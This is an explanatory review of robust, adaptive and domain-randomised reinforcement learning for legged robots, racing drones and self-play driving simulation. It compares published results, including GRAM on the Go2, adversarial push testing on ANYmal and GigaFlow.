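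On the real robot, GRAM has to tell whether the estimate of $z$ is reliable. To do this, Queeney and colleagues add a small extra network, an epinet, whose output depends on random numbers as well as on the robot's history. Its output is the difference between a network that learns and a random network that stays fixed. Training demands the right $z$ whatever the random numbers are, so on familiar histories the learning network comes to cancel the fixed one. On an unfamiliar history it has not learned to cancel anything, and different random numbers give different estimates. GRAM makes eight estimates at each step and computes their mean, $\hat\mu_t$, and their total variance, $v_t$. The policy then receives

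$$\hat z_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,z_{\text{rob}}+\alpha_t\,\hat\mu_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\exp\!\big(-\beta\max(v_t-\delta,\,0)\big)$$

where $z_{\text{rob}}$ is the vector of eight zeros. When $\alpha_t=1$, the policy is fully adaptive. As $\alpha_t$ approaches 0, the estimate shrinks towards zero and the policy moves into its robust mode.

The designer can set the constants $\delta$ and $\beta$ using only data from familiar contexts. Queeney and colleagues set $\delta$ at the 90th percentile of the variance seen in those contexts, and chose $\beta$ so that $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile. Suppose those percentiles are 2 and 6. Then $\beta=\ln(100)/4\approx1.15$. A variance of 2 or less leaves $\alpha_t$ at 1, a variance of 3 gives 0.32, and a variance of 4 gives 0.1. The policy is mostly in its robust mode well before the variance reaches the top of its familiar range. By design, the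 policy becomes at least slightly more cautious on about one step in ten, even in familiar contexts.

### Returns in simulation

Queeney and colleagues tested the policies in three groups of conditions. The in-distribution group used the training contexts. The near group had a 6 kg payload, a 5° slope, ground with 5 cm of roughness, or a frozen back hip joint. The far group had a 9 kg payload, a 10° slope, 10 cm of roughness, or a random frozen joint. The scores are total rewards for following the commanded velocity, scaled from 0 to 1.

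| Policy | In-distribution | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The reward function in the first version can be used to convert the in-distribution scores roughly into speed errors. For forward and sideways speed, the reward is $e^{-e_v^2/0.25}$, where $e_v$ is the error in metres per second. If a steady speed error accounted for all the lost reward, a score of 0.94 would correspond to an error of about 0.12 metres per second and a score of 0.87 to about 0.19. That is a noticeable loss of accuracy for a robot whose commanded speed was at most one metre per second in each direction.

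Comparing the robust policy with the domain-randomisation policy best isolates the adversary's effect. In the first version, Queeney and colleagues gave both policies the same inputs, so the main difference is that no adversary pushed the domain-randomisation policy. If the same holds for the published results, the pushes lowered the score by 0.06 in-distribution, left it unchanged in the near group and raised it by 0.16 in the far group. Adaptation hardly mattered, with the adaptive policy scoring within 0.01 of domain randomisation in every column. Queeney and colleagues noted in the first version that moderate variations like these need little adaptation.

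Robust training gave no benefit in the near group, even though a 6 kg payload is twice the training maximum and no training run included a slope. This is some evidence against the view that robust training helps wherever conditions are unfamiliar. Perhaps the robust policy's caution lowered its score there about as much as its stability raised it. The near score is also an average over four different conditions, so a gain in one could have offset a loss in another.

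Whether robust training is worthwhile on these numbers depends on how often the robot meets far conditions. Compared with the adaptive policy, it loses 0.07 in-distribution and gains 0.17 in the far group. If a share $q$ of operation is far and the rest is in-distribution, the two policies tie when

$$0.07\,(1-q)=0.17\,q,\qquad q=\frac{0.07}{0.24}\approx 0.29$$

Robust training therefore has a higher average return than the adaptive policy only if far conditions make up more than about 29% of operation, ignoring the near group. The two policies differ by only 0.01 in the near group, so the threshold would drop to about 6% if all other conditions were near rather than in-distribution. GRAM breaks even with the adaptive policy when far conditions make up just 11% of operation, again ignoring the near group, where GRAM has the best score. It scores only 0.02 lower than the adaptive policy in-distribution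 and 0.16 higher in the far group.

"Far" means far from the training conditions, not beyond what the robot can do, so a share of 29% is not as high as it sounds. Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI* lists a weight of about 15 kg, a normal payload of 7 to 8 kg and a maximum payload of 10 to 12 kg, depending on the version. An owner who respects the normal rating would never load the robot with 9 kg. The maximum slope is 30° to 40°, so the robot can easily handle a 10° slope, and one working in a hilly park might be on such a slope for half the day.

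### Why a fall may deserve more weight

The averages count a fall only as lost reward. A robot that follows its commands perfectly for 18 seconds of a 20-second run, then falls and earns nothing afterwards, scores 0.90, above the robust policy's in-distribution average of 0.87. But a real fall can break the robot or its load, or hurt someone nearby. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, including legged ones.

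A designer can add a penalty for falls to the calculation. Suppose the robust policy prevents a fall in half of all far runs, neither policy falls in-distribution, and the designer subtracts one point, the score of a perfect run, for each fall. The gain in far conditions would rise from 0.17 to 0.67, and the break-even share would drop from 29% to about 9%. The simulation results do not include the number of falls, so nobody can calculate the actual break-even share from them.

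The same issue affects the training of GRAM's adversary, which learns to lower the robot's return. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried this on ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot. The adversary learned to disrupt the robot's speed-keeping and raise its motor torques, but failed to make it fall. Another adversary was more successful; it lost a point for every step on which the robot stayed up and earned extra for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its motors. GRAM's adversary may still cause plenty of falls, since a sudden change of one metre per second is a much rougher disturbance than the ones Shi and colleagues allowed. But a policy trained against an adversary rewarded for causing falls might protect the robot better than the scores of 0.59 and 0.58 suggest, or protect it equally well with smaller drawbacks.

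### How much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate

Queeney and colleagues also tested three altered versions of GRAM. The first was trained in the same way but ignored the uncertainty estimate and always used the mean estimate of $z$. In the second, each simulated robot stayed in one mode for whole runs. The third used two separately trained policies, one robust and one adaptive, and switched between them when the uncertainty crossed a threshold.

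| Version | In-distribution | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| No uncertainty estimate in use | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| No swapping of modes within runs | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two separate policies | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The uncertainty estimate contributes little. Without it, GRAM still scores 0.55 in the far group, compared with 0.42 for the adaptive policy. So 0.13 of GRAM's 0.16 advantage comes from training one network in both modes, and only 0.03 from moving between the modes after deployment. In the other two groups, the version without the estimate scores 0.01 higher, which is within the spread of the results. In the first version of the study, Queeney and colleagues suggest that robust training regularises the whole policy, because both modes share the same weights. Being pushed during robust training presumably makes the robot somewhat sturdier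 in the adaptive mode too.

The two separate policies did no better in far conditions than the adaptive policy alone, although one of the pair was trained for robustness. GRAM's uncertainty readings suggest why. In unfamiliar conditions $\alpha_t$ was moderate on average and low only at certain steps, so a threshold would probably switch to the robust policy only briefly. The robust policy would then have to control a robot in mid-stride, in a posture that its own actions would not have produced. GRAM's network was trained on such switches, because the simulated robots kept swapping modes. The drop from 0.58 to 0.46 when the swapping stopped also fits this explanation.

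A later experiment on the same model of robot had a similar result, although it disturbed the camera images rather than the dynamics. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 to climb and jump using a depth camera, and to fall back on its sense of its own body when the images became unreliable. Their teacher practised with its view of the terrain randomly removed. The student then learned to estimate its uncertainty and to shut out camera features that looked corrupted. With badly corrupted images, a version whose teacher had never practised blind failed every simulated run on all five types of ground. A version with the blind practice but neither of the student's added abilities succeeded in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the ground, and the full method succeeded in 95% to 100%. Most of the improvement again came from learning a fallback behaviour, while detecting when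 to use it added a smaller but worthwhile amount.

Wang and colleagues switch the terrain features on or off abruptly instead of blending them gradually, because their teacher was trained only with the features complete or blanked out, never at partial strength. To prevent flickering, they turn the features off when a reliability score drops below 0.5 and back on only when it reaches 0.8. The same objection to blending could apply to GRAM, whose training also uses either $z$ or zeros. Blending did no visible harm in GRAM's simulation results, perhaps because the context encoder's outputs start near zero and move away from it during training, which exposes the policy to intermediate values.

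If joint training accounts for most of the gain in robustness, becoming robust may reduce performance by less than the robust policy's loss of 0.07 suggests. Shi and colleagues found something similar when they further trained a policy that had already learned to cross difficult terrain, with a 5% chance of meeting a learned adversary in place of random disturbances. Its average speed error across four types of ground changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. They warn that too large a share of adversarial runs makes a policy overcautious.

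### When the training range includes the heavy load

In the results so far, the 9 kg test payload was three times the heaviest load in training. Queeney and colleagues repeated the training with payloads of up to 9 kg and ran the same test. The robust policy had beaten the adaptive one after training on the narrow range, but after training on the wide range it was too cautious and the adaptive policy did best. GRAM came close to the better of the two each time. Its uncertainty under the 9 kg load was high after the narrow-range training. After the wide-range training it was low, so GRAM stayed mostly in its adaptive mode.

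Wide training makes it harder to find a single gait that works throughout, because the body can now weigh anything from 14 to 24 kg and the adversary still pushes it. The adaptive policy can infer the load from its recent movements and use its heavy-load gait only for heavy loads. In the first version, at least, the robust policy received no history beyond its own last action, so it had little information about the load and needed behaviour that was safe across the whole range. Some of its caution may therefore come from lack of memory rather than from the adversary. Testing a robust policy with memory would show how much. GRAM has memory and did not become overcautious.

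The first version of the study reports a similar result for a different kind of variation. Adding training runs with one frozen joint made the robustly trained policy more conservative in familiar conditions. The adaptive policy coped better with conditions just outside the new training range but still failed in conditions far outside it.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of overcaution in a simulated two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg, which had to carry a 15 kg load. A policy trained with domain randomisation over loads of up to 3 kg completed about 3% of its walking tasks, and one trained with loads of up to 20 kg completed none. The second policy kept the robot stable by crouching so low that it walked on its knees, which counted as failure because the task was to walk upright. An adaptive policy trained on the same wide range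 completed 70%, though its success varied a lot between training runs. None of these policies had trained against an adversary, so excessive caution doesn't require a worst-case objective. Making one policy cover very different conditions without a way to tell them apart can be enough to cause it.

Dai and colleagues also tried estimating the context directly instead of leaving the policy to infer it. They estimated the added load or the floor's friction from recorded movements, then trained a policy in a simulator set to that value. This worked for the load, with 96% success. On a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the estimate was 0.89 and the resulting policy never succeeded, while the adaptive policy completed 95% of tasks.

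The payload reversal means that when a heavy load is foreseeable, it is better to include it in the training range and use a policy that can recognise it. Robust training is more useful for conditions that nobody thought to include. A claim such as "robust policies generalise better than adaptive ones" is also incomplete without the training range, because that range determined which policy did better on the same robot with the same 9 kg load.

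### On the real robot

In the hardware trials, the robot had to walk six metres at a commanded speed of one metre per second. Each policy made five attempts in each of seven settings, with no further training. All three policies finished every attempt in the four moderate settings, so the table gives average times in seconds.

| Setting | Robust | Adaptive | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | 8.07 | 8.62 | 7.95 |
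| Frozen back hip | 8.79 | 9.33 | 7.70 |
| 5° downhill | 7.05 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| 5° uphill | 10.92 | 12.51 | 10.03 |
| Average | 8.71 | 9.38 | 8.17 |

In simulation, the adaptive policy had a clear lead in familiar conditions, but on the ordinary floor the real robot took half a second longer with it than with the robust policy. Queeney and colleagues attribute the adaptive policy's slow times to the sim-to-real gap. A real Go2 differs from the simulated one in ways that the random contexts did not cover, so even a flat laboratory floor was somewhat unfamiliar to a policy trained in simulation. On this account, the robust policy was faster on the real robot because its resistance to pushes also helped it handle small errors in the simulator.

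The explanation is plausible, though the two measurements are not quite the same. The simulated score covers turning and walking in all directions, while the hardware trials timed only forward walking. A robot that walked faster than commanded would get a better time but a worse score. This is unlikely to explain the reversal, because every average speed was below one metre per second.

If the explanation is right, the break-even calculation changes, because robust training's 0.07 in-distribution disadvantage may exist only in the simulator. If ordinary real floors behave more like the near group, where the two policies performed almost equally well, the threshold would be closer to 6% than to 29%. A better simulator or a broader training range could restore the adaptive policy's advantage. Queeney and colleagues deliberately kept their range narrow to see how the methods behave outside it,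 whereas other teams train adaptive policies on many kinds of terrain.

The policies differed more in the three difficult settings, where the robot carried a 9 kg payload, crossed a slippery whiteboard, or walked down a ramp onto soft foam. The table shows how many times out of five each policy succeeded.

| Setting | Robust | Adaptive | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Slippery whiteboard | 3 | 2 | 5 |
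| Ramp to foam | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total out of 15 | 12 | 2 | 15 |

In the invented warehouse, the careful policy did worse on foam, but in the robot test the robust policy reached the goal in four trials out of five and the adaptive policy in none. Training against pushes therefore carried over to a surface whose physics the simulator did not model at all. A foot that sinks into foam jolts the body sideways or forwards, which may be similar enough to a push for the same reactions to work.

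The robust policy failed three times, each time because the wide gait it had learned got the robot stuck. Getting stuck is a milder failure than falling over, and the wide stance is presumably also what kept the robot upright when the adversary pushed it in training.

Many of the adaptive policy's failures happened when the robot first stepped onto the foam or the whiteboard. For the next third of a second, the policy's history covers both the old surface and the new one, a mixture that probably never occurred in training. On the whiteboard, this may matter more than the slipperiness itself. Training included friction as low as 0.05 times normal, so the whiteboard's grip could well be inside the training range, even though Queeney and colleagues class the setting as far out-of-distribution.

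Five trials per setting are enough to support some of these comparisons. If the robust and adaptive policies were equally reliable, a lead as large as 12 successes to 2 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But almost all of that lead comes from the payload and the foam, and the 3 to 2 score on the whiteboard is no evidence of a difference. The evidence that GRAM is more reliable than the robust policy is weak. If three failures fell at random among the 30 trials of those two policies, all three would be the robust policy's about 11% of the time. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

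Queeney and colleagues say that GRAM may fail in extreme conditions, because its robustness depends on how well the training adversary represents the worst case. They used one robot and one standard kind of adversary, which only pushes the robot, and they propose trying other robust methods and less structured surroundings. The robot did walk outdoors under the GRAM policy, over grass, a storm drain, uneven dirt and wood chips, but they present those walks as qualitative demonstrations, without success rates.

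## Legged robots trained on varied terrain and physics

Designers trained some of the best-known walking robots without an adversary. They varied the simulated ground, the robot's physics or both, and maximised the average reward. The Go2 experiments could not show how much a robot can gain from such variation, because the robot trained only on flat, solid ground and within a deliberately narrow range of conditions.

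### From rigid hills to mud and snow

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 44 kg, to walk without cameras. The simulated ground was always rigid and consisted of hills, fields of square steps up to 30 cm high, and staircases. The researchers also varied the friction, added noise to the sensor readings and applied outside forces to the body. The final policy learned from a teacher policy that was given information about the terrain, and its input was the last two seconds of joint and body movements.

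The real robot then crossed mud, moss, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, 0.34 in mud and 0.25 through vegetation. An older controller, which relied on an explicit model of the robot, averaged 0.20 on both moss and mud and failed in thick vegetation. The two controllers differ in almost everything, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from varied training. The learned controller also drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Four missions without a failure are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about half.

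Lee and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the robot's surroundings from the policy's internal signals. When the robot carried a 10 kg load, which training had not included, the reconstruction contained a downward force on the body. In vegetation, it contained a force opposing the robot's motion. Training had included external forces, so the policy apparently handled an unfamiliar load or bush as a familiar kind of push, which may explain why training on rigid ground was enough.

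A year later, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) got similar results in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) with an adaptive policy on the A1, a 12 kg robot from Unitree. They trained the policy in simulation on uneven but rigid ground, with friction from 0.05 to 4.5, payloads of up to 6 kg, and motors at 90% to 110% of their usual strength. Outdoors, the robot crossed sand, mud, dirt and tall vegetation without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail, and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles.

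Kumar and colleagues also compared the adaptive policy with domain randomisation in simulation. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second. The domain-randomised policy succeeded in 62.4% of runs, the adaptive policy in 73.5%, and a policy that knew the true context in 76.2%. They call the domain-randomised policy very conservative. It covered 1.13 metres on average, compared with 1.34 metres for the adaptive policy, although part of that difference must come from runs that ended early in a fall.

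The A1 crossed a memory foam mattress in all five trials, whereas the adaptive Go2 policy failed all five on foam. Both policies came from the same kind of teacher-student training, but the A1 had trained on uneven ground, where a foot often lands earlier or later than expected, and the Go2 had not. Training on rough ground may have given the A1 some of the protection that the robust Go2 policy got from its adversary. This comparison is only suggestive, because the foam was different and the Go2 had to walk at one metre per second, while the A1 earned no extra reward for going faster than 0.35 metres per second.

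Because of that limit, the A1 results also show little about the loss of nominal speed. Lee and colleagues describe ANYmal's gait as fairly conservative too, but they attribute this to the robot being blind and having to feel out the ground with its body.

### Varying the robot's own physics

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, examined whether the robot's own mass, motors and delays need to vary in training. They trained Laikago, another Unitree quadruped, in a simulator whose physics never changed, and the policies worked on the real robot without any adaptation. The robot stayed upright with 10 kg on its back while trotting and 8 kg while pacing. An earlier team had tried the same kinds of motion on the same model of robot, but their policies did not transfer directly.

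Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors pulled the joints towards the target angles with a low stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian. The earlier team had used a stiffness of 220 and no velocity estimate. Without the estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. With the stiffness raised to 160, the trotting robot sometimes kicked its feet backwards before they touched the ground, and transfer failed again. Randomising mass, inertia, stiffness and delay in training did not fix either policy.

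The table gives the largest disturbances that the pacing policies survived in simulation, averaged over three policies for each design.

| Disturbance | Original design | No velocity estimate | No velocity estimate, randomised physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 20 kg | 18 kg | 9 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 12 ms | 38 ms |
| Sideways push | 43 N | 22 N | 13 N |

Randomisation tripled the delay the robot could tolerate, but this did not help because the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. It also halved the added mass the robot could tolerate, even though mass was one of the randomised quantities.

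Xie and colleagues also applied randomisation to the original trotting design, which didn't need it. Top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the real robot. Randomising only the delay was more useful. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds coped with a delay of 32 milliseconds, while one trained without delays coped with only 17. The real robot again matched the simulation. They therefore recommend randomising only the quantities that the simulator gets badly wrong.

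These results are compatible with the outdoor ones. Laikago walked on flat ground and gentle slopes, and Xie and colleagues accept that difficult terrain calls for varied surroundings in training. They object to varying the robot's own parameters without a reason. Laikago's policy also had no memory beyond what its velocity estimate supplied, so, like the robust Go2 policy, it had to use one gait for the whole range.

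### How wide the range should be

Few studies of walking robots vary how widely the simulated physics ranges during training and then measure speed on hardware. Speed is easier to measure with a racing drone, because it is the whole task. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) used a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger. They fitted a simulator to each drone from flight data, then trained specialist policies with every fitted parameter varying by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained a general policy on parameter ranges broad enough to include both drones.

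Each policy made three 12-second flights around a figure-eight course with seven gates. The table gives average speeds in metres per second and the average number of gates passed. The simulated flights started from the same positions as the real ones.

| Training range | 5-inch, simulated speed | 5-inch, real speed | 5-inch, real gates | 3-inch, simulated speed | 3-inch, real speed | 3-inch, real gates |
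|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3 | 7.3 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 8.7 | 46 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 39 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 8.1 | 48 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 35 |
| 30% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 42 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 37 |
| General | 9.1 | 7.8 | 46 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 31 |

In simulation, specialists trained without randomisation were fastest. On the real drones, they soon stopped passing through the gates, and those trained with 10% randomisation were fastest. Whether randomisation lowers nominal performance therefore depends on whether "nominal" refers to simulated or real flight. Increasing randomisation from 10% to 30% slowed the real 5-inch drone by 19% and the 3-inch drone by 10%.

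The wider range narrowed the sim-to-real gap, which for the 5-inch drone's speed fell from 1.9 metres per second at 10% to 1.0 at 30%. But the drone was slower at 30%, so the gap is as poor a guide to performance here as the generalisation gap was on the warehouse floors.

A single general policy flew both drones, but about 10% slower than the best specialist on each. On the 5-inch drone it passed as many gates as the 10% specialist, but on the 3-inch drone it passed a fifth fewer. In simulation, every specialist crashed on the other drone in at least 99.8% of runs, while the general policy crashed in 1.2% of runs on the 5-inch drone and 5.4% on the 3-inch.

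The general policy trained on much broader ranges than the 30% specialist, yet it flew the 5-inch drone faster and passed more gates, so the width of the training ranges does not explain every result in the table. A likely reason is that the specialist's training varied each motor's effect separately, so one motor could be far more effective than another, whereas the general policy's training kept the four motors closely matched. Training on such unbalanced drones could lead a policy to fly more slowly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns generally about such implausible combinations and recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising what remains uncertain.

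Adaptation did not recover the lost speed. Ferede and colleagues gave one version of the policy its recent states and actions and another the drone's true parameters, but neither clearly raised the reward. They suspect that longer training or better tuning might help.

Randomising simulator parameters over a wider range does not cover differences that the simulator cannot express. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, their work on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100 kg humanoid. They note that a designer has to choose a range that balances generalisation against performance, but can vary only the parameters that the simulator exposes.

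Their own method changes the kind of variation instead of its width. They start from the observation that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque at the joints:

$$\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G+\bar\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{input}}+\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;p)$$

The left-hand side contains the unmodified simulator's terms for inertia, motion, gravity and contact, where $\ddot q$ is the joint acceleration. On the right, $\tau_{\text{input}}$ is the torque from the motors and $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ is the extra torque, which depends on the state $s$ and the changed parameters $p$. If inertia rises by 20% and nothing else changes, the extra torque is $-0.2\,\bar M\ddot q$, which resists acceleration. Widening the range of inertias makes this torque larger but doesn't change its form. A gearbox that sticks at certain angles, or a floor that gives way, may produce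 torques that no setting of the usual parameters can reproduce.

Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with a small neural network and draw new random weights for it at the start of each episode. This network has no objective and is not trained, so the method still varies the training conditions without searching for the worst case. The resulting policies walked on the real TOCABI robot without further training. They also handled unfamiliar friction, rough ground and altered dynamics better than policies from existing methods.

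Randomisation does not always slow a robot down. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with randomisation were slightly faster in simulation than policies trained without it. However, randomising the strength of the motor response did not clearly improve real-world success.

### New arrangements of footholds

A blind robot can feel its way over mud, but on stepping stones it has to know where the next stone is. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, trained two controllers of the same design, one for the four-legged ANYmal-D and one for GR-1, a humanoid made by Fourier. Each controller receives a grid of ground heights around the robot, with 416 points for ANYmal-D. A small network first describes the shape of the ground near each point. An attention module then gives each point a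 weight that depends on the robot's movement and its command, and passes a weighted average to the rest of the controller:

$$m=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $q$ is a list of $d$ numbers that encodes the robot's movement and command, while $k_i$ and $v_i$ encode the ground near point $i$. A point gets more weight the more closely its $k_i$ matches $q$. The largest weights fell on the robot's next foothold, although training used no foothold labels.

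In the first of two training stages, the robots had a perfect map and a basic set of terrains, which for ANYmal-D were stairs, pits, rough ground, pallets, gaps and square stones. After this stage alone, ANYmal-D could cross pentagonal stones, beams, ring-shaped steps and rough hills in simulation, and GR-1 could cross single-file stones, narrow pallets and consecutive gaps, all of which were new to them. He et al. also trained three other network designs on the same basic terrains, and all had substantially lower success rates on the unseen ones. Generalisation to new terrain therefore depends on the network design as well as the variety of training terrain.

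The second stage added most of these new terrains to the training, along with sensor errors and pushes. The remaining test was an obstacle course absent from both stages, and both robots completed it in every simulated attempt. He and colleagues report success rates 26.5% higher than those of a controller that combines learning with a planner, and 77.3% higher than those of an earlier learned controller. These comparisons used training terrains, so they measure the range of skills the controller mastered rather than its ability to generalise.

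Both robots crossed stones, gaps and narrow beams in the real world too. ANYmal-D mapped the ground with its own sensors. GR-1 got its map from a motion-capture system and a ready-made model of the terrain, so its tests show that it could place its feet but not that it could perceive an unfamiliar course.

When ANYmal-D trained on all the terrains from the start, it had lower success rates on almost every one than with two-stage training, even when it had a perfect map. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that drawing terrain uniformly at random produced a weaker teacher policy than a schedule that favoured terrain on which the current policy made good progress 50% to 90% of the time. On terrain that is too hard, the robot fails early and learns little.

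*HuMBLE* (2026) also delayed the difficult ground, but for a different reason. Its humanoid walked well in simulation but often stumbled in reality, because its ankles did not yield when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The paper added uneven ground to expose the policy to more ankle angles and impacts, but only halfway through the teacher's training, so that the robot could first learn the style of the human movements it was copying.

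### Failures that random variety missed

Random variation rarely produces the exact sequence of small disturbances that makes a robot fall. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simple blind controller for ANYmal. Random pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, but a learned adversary with the same limit made the robot fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it with joysticks, which controlled both the pushes and part of the robot's commands, and three succeeded.

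Training a similar controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons increased the force needed to topple it, but an adversary could still topple it using no more than 100 newtons. Retraining the controller against the adversary further increased the force needed.

The harder target was a controller that had been used in the DARPA competition and rarely failed in the field. It had a memory and a map of the ground. The adversary could issue bad movement commands of up to half a metre per second, add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons of force. No single attack made the robot fall, but any two together did.

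The failure also occurred on a real robot. Shi and colleagues attacked it using only the commands and tilt errors, because they could not reproduce the foot forces accurately. The robot lost its balance when the tilt error could reach 3° but not when they limited it to 2°, exactly as in simulation. The robot's ordinary tilt estimates can already be wrong by almost 3° on flat indoor ground, so the size of the disturbance is realistic, even if the damaging sequence is rare. The hardware test covered only misleading observations and commands, because the part of the attack that changed the dynamics was run only in simulation.

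After retraining, new adversaries could not topple the robot even with tilt errors of up to 5°, in simulation or on hardware. The robot also balanced better on the wet whiteboard and the mattress, which suggests that some of the protection extended to disturbances the adversary had not produced.

That protection can be narrow, as another of their experiments shows. They trained the simple controller with pushes only from roughly in front and behind, and the first adversary learned to topple it by pushing it to the left. Retraining made it resist leftward pushes, but it was still weak against rightward ones, even though the robot's body is nearly symmetrical. A second adversary found that weakness, and a second round of retraining largely removed it. The competition controller had trained on much more varied disturbances before its retraining, which may be why its protection was broader. Its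 resistance to new attacks still doesn't guarantee that it has no other weaknesses, because each adversary tends to settle on one way of causing a fall and can miss others.

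## Driving policies trained by large-scale self-play

The dynamics of driving depend on grip and weight, but also in large part on other drivers. For example, whether a gap in traffic stays open depends on what the driver behind it does. A driving simulator therefore has to supply other drivers. Recorded ones repeat their original path whatever the car does, and hand-written ones follow a few fixed rules. In self-play, copies of the policy drive all the other cars, so they react to what the car does and improve as the policy improves.

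*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took this approach much further than earlier work. Its simulator, GigaFlow, uses no recordings of human driving.

### One policy for every road user

GigaFlow runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors. Each world holds up to 150 agents on one of eight town maps from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Random stretching, shearing and mirroring turn the eight maps into 128 variants. Every agent starts at a random place on the road with a random destination, and one neural network controls all the agents, whether they are cars, lorries, cyclists or pedestrians. An agent observes the road layout, the traffic lights and the position, size and velocity of its 20 nearest neighbours, but not their destinations.

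The agents vary in length from 0.8 to 7 metres, and their response to throttle and steering ranges from 80% to 125% of normal. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The training algorithm ignores the experience of these faulty agents, so the policy learns to cope with their behaviour but not to copy it.

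Each simulated step lasts 0.3 seconds. Every hour, GigaFlow simulates and learns from 4.4 billion steps, or 7.2 million kilometres of driving. A full run takes just under ten days and covers a trillion steps, which amounts to 1.6 billion kilometres and about 9,500 years of driving. At the stated price of under $5 per million kilometres, a full run costs less than $8,000.

This speed is possible partly because the agents receive lists of coordinates instead of camera images and the policy network has only about three million parameters. The algorithm also discards the around 80% of steps where the result was almost exactly what the agent expected, such as driving straight between junctions. This more than doubles the training speed.

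### Reward weights as an input

The agents also have different driving styles, because GigaFlow gives each one a different reward. An agent gains reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light, reversing and harsh acceleration. At the start of each episode, GigaFlow draws random weights for most of these terms and gives them to the policy as an input. This is reward conditioning. In simplified form, for agent $i$,

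$$R_i=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,R_k,\qquad a_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_i,w_i)$$

where $R_k$ are the reward terms, $w_i$ is the agent's list of weights and $o_i$ is what it observes.

Suppose an agent's destination is worth 1 point and lies just past a red light. GigaFlow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so waiting ten seconds lowers the destination's value by about 0.03 points and waiting a minute lowers it by about 0.18. If the penalty for crossing on red is 1 point, the agent does best to wait in either case. If the penalty is 0.1, it should wait ten seconds but not a minute, and if the penalty is 0.02, it should drive straight through. The same network has to produce all of these behaviours, depending on the penalty weight it receives.

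Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds so that long waits would not teach the policy to run them. In tests, the policy still waits at much longer red lights. The researchers attribute this to its purely reactive design, since a policy with no memory has no record of how long it has been waiting.

Each agent knows its own weights but not its neighbours', so its own style is like a labelled floor in the warehouse example and theirs are like unlabelled ones. After training, the designer can set the weights to cautious values and get a careful driver that has practised among reckless ones. GigaFlow is a form of domain randomisation, because it maximises average reward over randomly varied traffic. It differs from adversarial training, which uses deliberately hostile traffic, because even a reckless GigaFlow agent is only trying to reach its own destination.

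### CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy in three closed-loop driving tests, with no further training for any of them. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and change what happens next, so a small steering error can grow into a crash. An open-loop test instead compares the policy's choices with those of a recorded driver, and the policy's choices don't affect the recording.

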